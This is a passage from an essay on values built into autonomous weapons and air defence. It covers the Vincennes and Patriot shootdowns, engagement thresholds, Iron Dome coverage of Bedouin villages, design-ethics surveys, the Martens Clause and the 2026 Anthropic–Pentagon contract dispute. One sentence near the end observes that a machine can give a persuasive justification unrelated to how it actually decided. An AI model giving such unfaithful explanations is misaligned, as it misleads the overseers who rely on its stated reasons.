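The settings seem less to blame, because Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded the flight accurately, but its large screens could not show altitude in real time. Rogers could see that the aircraft was approaching, but he relied on spoken reports in a noisy room for its altitude. The omission hid one of the facts that best distinguish a climbing airliner from a diving attacker, though there is no evidence that the designers thought about airline passengers when they left altitude off the screens. Crowe recommended changing the displays.

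*The Fog of War*, a later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, gives the software a larger role. In its account, the computer had reassigned the airliner's old track number to an American jet that really was descending. Rogers asked about the old number and got an answer that correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigation had found no mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. If the Navy's history is right, investigators blamed a frightened sailor for a decisive mistake that was partly a design fault.

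### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a board of inquiry. The board attributed the misclassification largely to the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. It thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

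Broad criteria miss fewer missiles but endanger more aircraft, so choosing them has the same effect as lowering the threshold for firing. Programmers could make that choice just by preparing for every enemy at once, without anyone deciding that the lives of a Tornado crew mattered less than those of a Patriot crew.

The procedures then left few chances to catch the mistake. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. The battery lacked one of the sets of identification codes that allied aircraft were using, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew followed their rules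 of engagement, so human error in the narrow sense played little part.

Another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the army had taught them.

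American Patriots engaged eleven targets in that war, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. A threshold of 0.75 applies to each shot, so an average of 82 per cent real attacks doesn't show that every shot met it. Nine obvious missiles can raise the average above the threshold even if no reasonable threshold would have allowed the other two shots.

The crews' task was also harder than their training suggested because missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. If a Patriot recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for every true one, so an alarm would have only a 20 per cent chance of being real. To reach 75 per cent, it could mistake no more than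 one aircraft in 12,000. These figures treat each flight as one chance for a mistake, but many flights passed several batteries, so the real requirement was probably stricter.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had better information and the confidence to disagree with the software, since the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power not to fire.

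Counting only the expected deaths from each mistake supports a low threshold. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would lead to fewer than ten. With *M* = 1,000 and *F* = 10, the threshold is about 1 per cent. But this calculation leaves out how the army's own pilots would react. A crew that used this threshold would fire at objects that were 99 per cent likely to be friendly, and pilots would soon refuse to fly near the battery.

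The figure of 1,000 deaths also makes sense only for a missile aimed at a crowded place, perhaps with a chemical warhead. The software classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. Shooting it down killed two airmen. If a missile aimed at the radar would have killed four soldiers, the threshold is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. A battery therefore needs different thresholds for different threats, and a classification error can lead it to apply the wrong one.

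### Villages on open ground

If an army's map marks an area as empty, the software counts no deaths there, so *M* = 0, the threshold becomes *F*/*F*, or 1, and the system never fires. Bedouin residents of the Negev, in southern Israel, have complained that the state treated their villages as empty ground.

Israel does not officially recognise many of these villages, and most of their houses are huts without shelters. In July 2014 residents and human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to order immediate protection. According to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, they argued that residents of most villages could not hear sirens, and they cited media reports that Iron Dome did not intercept rockets heading for the villages. The association says the state told the court at the hearing that the villages needed no more shelters and advised residents to lie on the ground. The day before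 the court ruled, a rocket killed a Bedouin man, Auda al-Wadj, and wounded four of his relatives.

The court rejected the petition because it would not interfere in operational decisions during the fighting. *Supreme Court Denied Urgent Petition for Immediate Protection for Bedouin Villages* (2014), a statement by the Negev Coexistence Forum, one of the petitioners, quotes the ruling. The judges wrote that they lacked data on how the army used Iron Dome, but believed that its protection rested on "practical considerations" and not on whether a village appeared on maps. Their belief about the maps is weak evidence because they had no data. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*, the judges also accepted the state's explanation that its resources were limited and the villages faced less danger.

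The state's later statements partly support the residents. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state* reports that the Justice Ministry listed bringing the villages into Iron Dome's protected space among its achievements, which implies that at least some had been outside it. Yet the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2021) complained that rockets had again hit villages because maps still showed them as "open areas". The Negev Coexistence Forum's *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets* (2023) says that the villages used to be classified this way and reports that officials now consider the whole region protected. The map is secret, so outsiders cannot tell when it changed or whether it changed everywhere.

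If the residents are right, the value choice was made in a setting, and the mistake came at the lowest level of the hierarchy. "Protect lives" became "protect populated places", which is reasonable, and then "protect places that official maps show as populated", which leaves out people whose homes are not on those maps. A dispute about planning permission would then have decided whom a missile defence protected, even though a rocket can kill people whether or not their homes have planning permission.

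The state instead attributes the choice to the procedure officials used to decide where to send scarce batteries. This is a serious argument, because a rocket is less likely to hit someone among scattered huts than in a city, so an army that wants to save the most lives with each interceptor will protect the city first. But if it follows that rule every time, the same people will always go unprotected. An army that wanted to give everyone a similar level of safety would place the same batteries differently.

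The lack of shelters also weakens the claim that the villages faced less danger, since a rocket that lands near a hut is more likely to kill someone. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected Bedouin Villages in Israel's War Zone* reports that Israel's State Comptroller found 165,000 Bedouin in the Negev lived in unregistered structures and had no protective buildings when the war began in October 2023. By January 2025 the state had installed 199 portable shelters and barriers, about one for every 830 people. Residents and rights groups had gone back to court in August 2024, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *Lack of protection in unrecognized villages*.

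Neither side blames human error. On both accounts, Iron Dome's crews did what the army had told them to do.

### Writing law and ethics into code

If values enter a weapon through maps and thresholds, engineers might do better to program legal and moral rules into it openly. The best-known early proposal is roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) explains that Arkin wanted an autonomous weapon to pass a series of tests before it used force. The tests were simplified versions of two rules in the laws of war, *distinction* (attack only military targets) and *proportionality* (do no excessive harm to civilians).

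*An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* objects that such limits are rigid and that enemies can exploit them, for example by hiding their weapons until the machine has passed. A program that recognises a Red Cross symbol in a laboratory may miss it on a battlefield. The paper concludes that preset limits will not work for ground weapons but may work for defensive systems at sea and in the air.

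That exception is plausible for unguided rockets, which carry nobody and follow predictable paths, but it is too permissive for air defence in general. The *Vincennes*, at sea, and the Patriots, guarding against air attack, were both defensive systems, and both killed people by mistake. A governor can apply its rules only to the labels it receives, so a rule against firing at friendly aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, which the software had already labelled a missile.

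But it might have done better than the crew of the *Vincennes*. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, which had the correct altitude and no military code for the airliner. So more automation might have prevented the 1988 accident, and more human doubt the one in 2003. The better approach in each case depended on whether the people or the software had the better information.

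In 2020 the philosopher Steven Umbrello and colleagues proposed designing autonomous weapons to act within an ethical code, by which they meant following the laws of war and the weapon's rules of engagement. This gives engineers a definite standard to design for. But investigators found that the crews of the *Vincennes* and of the Patriot that hit the Tornado had both acted within their rules of engagement. A machine could meet the same standard and still shoot down an airliner if its rules were as permissive and its information as bad.

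Boshuijzen-van Burken, who also wants to design values into autonomous weapons, replies that Umbrello and colleagues treat a weapon as neutral until somebody adds the legal rules. She argues that the weapon is already full of value choices, because engineers have decided what kind of sensors it has and how many, whether it relies more on images or on voices, how it weighs its data, and whether it should err towards false alarms or missed threats. She accepts the law as a minimum, but doubts that programmers can copy it into software without making more value choices.

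The Tornado case strongly supports her argument. The criteria for recognising a missile contained no legal or moral language, yet they had more effect on who died than the rules of engagement did. Her argument also affects how an army should check a weapon, because lawyers who review only the rules will miss the settings that determine when the rules apply.

Proportionality is particularly hard to program because it compares military advantage with civilian harm, and both are uncertain. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) discusses how to account for that uncertainty. Suppose one way of intercepting a missile is certain to kill one person with debris, while another has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so a program that only multiplies deaths by their probability will treat the two options as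 equal. A commander might reasonably prefer the first, to avoid a small chance of disaster, or the second, to avoid choosing a certain death.

The two sides of the comparison may also have no common unit. A commander has to judge whether destroying an enemy radar is worth a risk to the people living beside it. The law has no rule for converting military advantage into civilian harm, so a programmer who turns "excessive" into a number has to invent one. An interceptor defending a town is an easier case, because the harm it might do and the harm it prevents are both deaths.

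More recent work looks for conflicts between rules before anyone uses a system. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start by asking the people affected what they want from a system. They turn the answers into goals and tasks, which a program translates into rules of the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". Another program then checks whether the rules are consistent. It can find a rule that the system could never follow without breaking another, and two rules that clash only in certain situations.

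They tried the method on a network of wearable medical sensors. The checker found that if a patient withdrew consent to some of the monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the system to stop and another required it to continue. The designers could then negotiate a solution with the people involved. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethical limits, such as safety, which nobody may trade away, from "soft" values, such as privacy, which allow compromise.

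Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a weapon, but it could help. One rule for a battery might be "when a missile is heading for the town, launch within five seconds". Another might be "when an aircraft does not identify itself, ask again and wait eight seconds before launching". A checker would detect that the battery cannot obey both rules if the object might be either a missile or an aircraft. The designers would have to settle the conflict in advance, and investigators could use a record of the decision to learn who had made it and why.

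The checker could not show the designers which rule should give way, whether the radar had classified the object correctly, or whether the map was complete. If a village were missing from the map, the rules could all be consistent and the battery would still let rockets fall on the village. Someone who knew people lived there would have to tell the designers.

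## Whose values go into the design

Value sensitive design is a method for finding out what matters to the people a technology affects and designing the technology accordingly. The computing researcher Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn developed it from the 1990s onwards. They and their colleagues define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life. This is looser than most philosophers' definitions, since people can consider the wrong things important.

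### Three stages and a pistol

In the *conceptual* stage, designers work out whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what to do if those values conflict. Friedman distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but don't use it. The crew of an air defence battery are direct stakeholders. Airline passengers and people who live where the debris falls are indirect ones, and designers often overlook them.

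In the *empirical* stage, researchers interview, survey or observe these people. They need to learn what people would give up for a value, since almost everyone favours both safety and speed. In the *technical* stage, engineers examine how an existing design helps or hinders the values, then change it or build a new one. A values hierarchy is one tool for this. Designers are supposed to repeat the stages, because people who see a prototype may realise they wanted something else.

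The results depend heavily on whom the designers consult. Some pistols have the safety catch built into the trigger, so the shooter doesn't have to move a separate lever before firing. The catch prevents accidents, which protects the owner and bystanders. But a separate lever gives the shooter a moment to reconsider, so removing it may make the person in front of the gun less safe. Designers who consult only shooters will record the change as a gain in safety.

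### Who should have a say

In 2019 Steven Umbrello suggested that designers of autonomous weapons should mainly use the values of military stakeholders. Soldiers have a strong claim because they know the conditions in which a weapon has to work, and they may die if it fails. But an army already has plenty of influence over the weapons it buys.

Citizens have a claim on the design because a democratic army uses force on their behalf and with their money. Allies have one too, since the British airmen whom a Patriot killed in 2003 had as much at stake in its criteria for recognising a missile as the American crew did. People under the flight path also have a claim because they bear a risk so that others will be safer.

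The hardest case is people on the other side in a war. Someone about to fire a rocket at a town has no right to a say in whether an interceptor stops it, but his neighbours have a right to have designers count their deaths as a harm. An army can't survey these neighbours during a war, and many might say they want the interceptor to fail. Designers can still consider their interests, without giving them a vote, by consulting aid organisations or people who used to live in the area.

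Even if everyone agreed on whom to ask, designers would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Seth Baum, who studies the ethics of AI, argues that designers can't avoid these choices by building a machine that learns society's values, because someone has to program whose views it learns and how it combines them.

The choice of whose values go into the design can determine who dies. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom live in an outlying district. Intercepting rockets over the district would kill three people there each year, while intercepting them later would kill one person in the rest of the city. If everyone votes for their own safety, the first plan wins by 99 to 1, although it kills three times as many people. Minimising expected deaths would favour the second plan.

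### A convoy near Mosul

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports the same experiment on two groups. The first was 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, of whom 149 were military and 227 were men. The second was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Everyone read about a convoy taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq. An armed drone protecting the convoy detects a car approaching at high speed. The car is carrying four people and what look like large weapons, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

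Participants read one of three versions. A person operated the drone in the first, and the drone was autonomous in the other two. The third version added that the drone "independently deliberates" between options and weighs the pros and cons. Participants then rated statements about the drone from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Where the table has two figures, they are the averages for the two autonomous versions.

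| Statement | Ministry staff, human-operated | Ministry staff, autonomous | Civilians, human-operated | Civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24 and 28 | about 30 | about 30 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67 and 72 | 58 | 66 and 70 |
| It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 and 30 | about 42 | about 42 |
| It is to blame | 23 | 15 and 18 | 29 | 49 and 50 |

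Civilians and ministry staff both worried more about the autonomous drone, although it did exactly what the human-operated one did. Only the ministry staff thought it showed less respect for human dignity. Civilians blamed the drone more when it was autonomous, but ministry staff blamed it less, possibly because they took "the drone" to include its operator when it had one.

The third version was meant to test whether people judge a weapon differently when it seems to have more agency, or capacity to act on its own decisions. None of the ratings in the table changed by more than five points between the two autonomous versions, though civilians did support the autonomous drone least, relative to the human-operated one, when it was described as deliberating. Verdiesen and colleagues changed the wording to suggest more agency but did not report how much agency readers ascribed to the drone.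 Perhaps agency matters little to people, or perhaps one sentence did not convince them that a drone can deliberate.

The scenario probably influenced the answers in other ways. In every version, participants were judging a weapon that had just killed five children. A car speeding towards a convoy is a familiar threat to soldiers who have served abroad, but not to most civilians. Neither sample was representative, and the ministry's staff had recruited one another, starting from about 40 people. Verdiesen and colleagues call the work exploratory and concede that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value.

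The findings about dignity may not apply to an interceptor that destroys a rocket with nobody on board, because people can object to a machine deciding to kill a person without objecting to one deciding to destroy a rocket. The worry about machines acting alone is more likely to apply, especially where airliners are nearby.

### Twelve experts and a rock

Two of the same researchers later tried a method that gave people time to discuss their answers. They invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions. The participants included soldiers, policymakers, academics, and people from industry and a campaigning organisation. Twelve gave usable answers.

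In this scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable, named the values at stake, discussed them and then ranked the options again. This was their first ranking:

1. The aircraft recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them.
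2. It recognises the weapons and asks for permission to attack.
3. It also identifies three enemy fighters by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and asks for permission.
4. It recognises the weapons and attacks by itself.
5. It identifies the fighters by their faces and attacks by itself.
6. None of the options is acceptable.

After the discussion, the fourth and fifth options changed places and the rest stayed where they were. The researchers concluded that discussing values can change what people find acceptable, but this change in the ranking is weak evidence for that. They combined the experts' rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each option's positions and puts the lowest total first. If two options are one point apart, a single expert who ranked them next to each other can reverse their order by swapping them, because the swap changes the gap by two points. Most of the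 experts said that they had not changed their rankings, or had not meant to.

The discussion was more informative. Military participants thought the 99 per cent figure made the aircraft more reliable, while a computer vision expert thought it was too uncertain. If the figure applied to each face separately and the errors were independent, the chance of identifying all three people correctly would be about 97 per cent (0.99³). Designers who recorded only that both sides valued reliability would have missed their disagreement.

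The experts' clear preference for warnings and human permission also suits the scenario, in which nobody had fired yet and the soldiers might have had time to respond. An interceptor crew may have only five seconds. The same experts might have accepted automatic firing at a missile, but the study doesn't show whether they would have.

### Australians on a budget

Surveys usually let people say that everything matters. In *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence*, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by making people give something up for the values they chose. They first held an anonymous online session with a range of stakeholders, who expressed a general concern for the environment and for geopolitical and economic stability, which seldom come up in arguments about autonomous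 weapons. The researchers then designed a survey about two machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs.

Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians completed the survey. The researchers chose and weighted the sample to match the population by age, gender and education. Participants acted as designers with a budget for about a quarter of the available improvements.

The submarine would detonate a mine by itself if it was 99 per cent sure that it had found one. Participants could add human control, better sensors, more parts from Australia and its allies, or more batteries. They were least likely to add human control. About 31 per cent added none, 61 per cent required a person's permission only when the submarine was less than 99 per cent sure, and 7 per cent required it for every detonation. Most participants (69 per cent) spread their money fairly evenly, while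 8 per cent spent most of it on human control.

For the drone, 40 per cent of participants chose video recordings of the bombings, 39 per cent an emergency communication system and 32 per cent extra battery power. Only 28 per cent chose human help with its decisions. Some of the other choices had little to do with the ethics of bombing. For example, people who had lost their phone and internet connections in bushfires wanted the communication system.

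Participants chose features on a budget, so their choices depended on prices as well as values, and the results do not show that most Australians think human control is unimportant. Suppose a participant has 10 units to spend. Human control costs 6 and is worth 8 to her, while recordings and batteries cost 5 each and are worth 5 each. If she buys human control, she gets 8 units of value and has too little money left for anything else. If she buys the other two, she gets 10, so she will leave out human control even though she values it most.

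It also matters that the researchers told participants the drone had hit the intended target in 98 per cent of cases. Many of those who wanted human control wanted it to prevent mistakes, so such a high figure would have made human control seem less necessary. One participant wrote that autonomy was fine "as long as the device is reliable and sensitive". At that rate of accuracy, ten out of 500 strikes would still hit the wrong target.

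Some people also changed their minds when the danger changed. Of those who had given the submarine no human control, 23 per cent paid to include it in the drone. In their written explanations, they often said that few people would be near an underwater mine, whereas bombs might fall on innocent people. This suggests that the public has no single view of how much control an autonomous weapon needs. An interceptor resembles both machines, since it targets an object, as the submarine does, but works in a sky where people fly.

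The researchers also misjudged what some features meant to people. They offered video recordings, the most popular choice, as a way to hold someone accountable, but participants often wanted them for settling disputes about what the drone had hit or for improving the drone. A designer who saw only the percentages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the value behind that choice.

### Preferences, secrecy and public relations

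Jacobs and Huldtgren, two researchers on the ethics of design, argued in 2018 that value sensitive design cannot distinguish moral values from preferences. If designers build in whatever most stakeholders want, they may badly harm a minority. In the city example, even a perfect survey could show that most people favour dropping debris on the outlying district.

The usual reply is to adopt a moral commitment before consulting anyone. Friedman and David Hendry treat justice as a value that every project must respect, whatever its stakeholders say. This would give the people in the district some protection, but it means abandoning the idea that designers can get all their values from consultation. Someone still has to argue for a particular account of justice. A survey can then show what people would lose under the rules and whether designers have overlooked anyone.

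Designers can also test whether an answer is more than a habit. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias. If people object to lowering an interceptor's engagement threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, designers can ask them whether they would raise it to 0.9 instead. People who object to both changes need a reason to think that 0.75 is about right. They may have one, but many people will find that they preferred 0.75 only because they were used to it.

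Secrecy is a more practical objection, because value choices are often in details that armies do not publish. Researchers can ask people about imaginary weapons instead, but the answers may not apply to the real one. They can also hold separate sessions for people with security clearance, but this leaves out most of the people affected.

People can sometimes give designers the information they need without learning any secrets. The Bedouin residents of the Negev did not need to see Iron Dome's map to tell the army where they lived. Secrecy prevented them from checking whether the army had used the information. An independent official with access to the map could check for them.

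A third objection is that nobody knows whether the method works for weapons. Few published projects in any technology have gone through all three stages, and a 2023 literature review found none for autonomous systems. Engineers may have done such work without publishing it, but the Dutch and Australian studies all stopped before anyone built anything. Military purchasing also makes repeating the process hard, because projects last for years and the people who carried out the first consultation may have changed jobs by the time there is a prototype.

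Defenders of the method can point to other technologies, such as quiet electric cars, an example Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken gives in a profile by UNSW Canberra. Carmakers designed the cars with drivers in mind, and made them dangerous to cyclists and blind pedestrians who could not hear them coming. Some countries now require the cars to make a noise. The example shows that designers can fix a car once they notice whom they forgot. But blind pedestrians could complain to their own government, which people in another country usually cannot do about a weapon.

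Consultation may also serve mainly to win acceptance for a weapon the army has already decided to buy. UNSW Canberra's profile lends this suspicion some support by describing technologies designed with ethical values in mind as "far more likely to earn societal acceptance". The Australian government funded the survey through a defence research centre. Although 33 per cent of participants opposed autonomous systems that select and attack targets, in the design tasks they could improve the submarine and the drone but not reject them.

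Wanting acceptance is not a fault in itself. If designers remove a real danger and people then accept the weapon, both the designers and the public gain. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who has served as a reserve soldier, argues that the army needs to know what worries society because it recruits from society. One way to tell consultation from public relations is to ask whether any result could have stopped the project. The Dutch expert panel at least had the option of rejecting every use of the weapon, which it ranked last.

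Finally, people who are easily overlooked are often hard to recruit. Boshuijzen-van Burken asks whether a drone should be able to detect that it is flying over land sacred to Indigenous Australians, and compares this to the protection that the laws of war give mosques and churches. Her team tried and failed to discuss the survey's design with often overlooked groups for whom it might not work well. None of the Dutch or Australian studies set out to seek the views of people in places where such weapons would be likely to strike.

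### Does public opposition have legal force?

Consulting the public may have a basis in law as well as being good practice. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague added the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it, to their convention on land warfare. Where no specific rule applies, the clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". A 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims repeats the idea.

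Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons already offend the public conscience. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against them, has suggested that using them may violate the Martens Clause. Others cite opposition from scientists, religious leaders and technology workers. Polls offer some support for the opponents' argument. Ipsos found in 2019 that 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

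One difficulty with treating this as a legal ban is that lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On a modest reading, a weapon is not legal merely because no treaty mentions it, and older principles still apply. On a more ambitious reading, the principles of humanity and public conscience can make a weapon illegal by themselves. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons favours the modest reading. The court affirmed the clause but did not conclude that every use of these weapons would be illegal, despite very wide public opposition to them.

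The other difficulty is finding out what the public conscience is. In the Australian survey, 54 per cent supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets. Australians may differ from people elsewhere, and the survey took place during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The wording of such questions also matters, because people asked about "killer robots" may picture something very different from people asked about a machine that clears mines.

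A definition can distort a poll even without emotive language. Lundgren and Wood argue that a definition of autonomous weapons should not settle later debates in advance. They criticise a former British definition that required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the government deny having any such systems. A poll that used that definition would measure attitudes to weapons that hardly anyone had, and not attitudes to Phalanx. With the definition that the UN expert group agreed in 2026, pollsters in different countries could at least ask the same question.

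Conscience also involves reflection, and people who answer a pollster in ten seconds may think differently once they have considered who would die if an army had no automatic defences, or if its defences shot down an airliner. Surveys that make people face such trade-offs probably come closer to what the clause means by conscience, though the Australian survey asked people to improve two machines, not to judge whether they should be legal.

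Public opposition therefore seems to count as evidence under the clause, but it doesn't decide the question. It would be stronger evidence if it persisted when people understood the weapon and the alternatives, and if researchers also found it in countries where people expect the weapon to be used against them. Public support has less legal weight and can't make an illegal weapon legal, because the clause exists to add protection where the law has gaps.

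### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that make AI models can also try to put their values into military systems by limiting how customers may use the models. In 2026, such limits led to a public fight between the American company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for "military AI dominance". The department instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported. It also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Under this approach, the law and the government, rather than the supplier, decide what the military may do with a model.

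Anthropic's model Claude was already helping the Department of War with intelligence analysis and planning. The company wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained why. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" for them. He added that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops and that proper safeguards did not yet exist.

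According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to declare the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to drop its limits. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because a department that depends heavily on a product has more reason to worry about restrictions on it. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's complaint that new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception.

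The department confirmed the designation in a letter of 4 March. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that private companies should have no role in operational decisions, and that the two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. That distinction is harder to apply than to state, because a rule against letting a model choose targets alone is a broad limit in a contract but takes effect in the middle of an operation.

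Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company and called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

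In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

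The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the ruling and wrote that the department does "what is right for the Country and our Warriors". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision "completely validates" its position. Anthropic disagreed, pointing to the California ruling, which remained in force, and then asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

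Each side has a good argument about who should decide. The department answers to elected politicians, and a military that had to ask its suppliers' permission for each new use would be hard to run. But "any lawful use" is a low standard when the law has few specific rules about autonomous weapons, and a company that knows its product's weaknesses may be right to refuse a use it considers unsafe. Amodei accepts that the department may choose other suppliers. The blogger garymarklevin reports in *AI AND THE DOD* that eight other companies have agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on the department's classified networks, so a weapon may still use AI even if Anthropic refuses to supply Claude for it.

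The exceptions might not have affected most air defences. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", which probably excludes a Phalanx gun or an Iron Dome battery that an operator can stop. Each side's wording also shows whose safety it had in mind. Amodei refused to put "America's warfighters and civilians" at risk, and Hegseth spoke of the country and its warriors. Unless Amodei meant to include foreign civilians, neither man mentioned people in other countries whom such a weapon might kill by mistake.

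## Whether a weapon could hold values of its own, and who answers for it

Anthropic's two exceptions expressed the company's values, whatever Claude itself may be like. People also supply the maps and thresholds in an air defence system. These can make the weapon embody the value of life, but they cannot make it hold that value as an officer does when she cares about the people she protects. Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that the officer embodies the value, since nobody designed her. Whether a machine could ever hold a value as she does is an open question.

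### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner keep appointments. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about things). Normal adults are the standard example. One machine can belong to more than one kind.

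The Phalanx gun, which follows fixed rules about speed and direction, is an ethical impact agent because it can save a ship or hit a friendly aircraft. It is also an implicit ethical agent, since its designers built it to protect the crew. It cannot consider whether protecting the crew is worth the risk to others.

A weapon with legal limits in its code, such as Arkin's ethical governor, works much like the cockpit alarm if its program only compares a label with a list and blocks the shot when they match. It looks like an explicit agent because its rules mention civilians and military targets, but to be explicit in Moor's sense, it would have to handle conflicts its programmers had not listed, such as a missile it could stop only by dropping debris near a hospital. Most proposals for coded limits therefore describe implicit agents.

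For a system that learns from data, the answer depends on what it learns. A network trained to tell drones from helicopters learns shapes and speeds, so it is no more explicit than Phalanx. A network that learned from commanders' past decisions about risks to civilians might come closer. Van de Poel warns that a machine that learns its ethics from its surroundings starts with no embodied values and may learn bad ones. If the commanders had taken greater risks with villagers than with city residents, the network could learn to do the same.

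Language models can now discuss moral dilemmas at length, so Moor's 2009 view that sophisticated explicit agents belonged to science fiction is out of date. He proposed judging a machine's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. But a machine can produce a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached the decision, so testers would also have to vary the situation and see whether its decisions changed as its stated reasons implied.

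Moor adds that a machine's competence does not settle whether people should let it decide. Someone could reasonably prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot knew what she ought to eat. By the same reasoning, an army could refuse to let a weapon decide whom to kill even if the weapon decided as well as an officer.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent as something interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They consider such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

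They imagine watching two agents, H and W, look after hospital patients. Both take in information, choose treatments and revise their methods. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a person and the other is a program, but an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell which is which. They argue that if the person counts as a moral agent on this evidence, the program must too.

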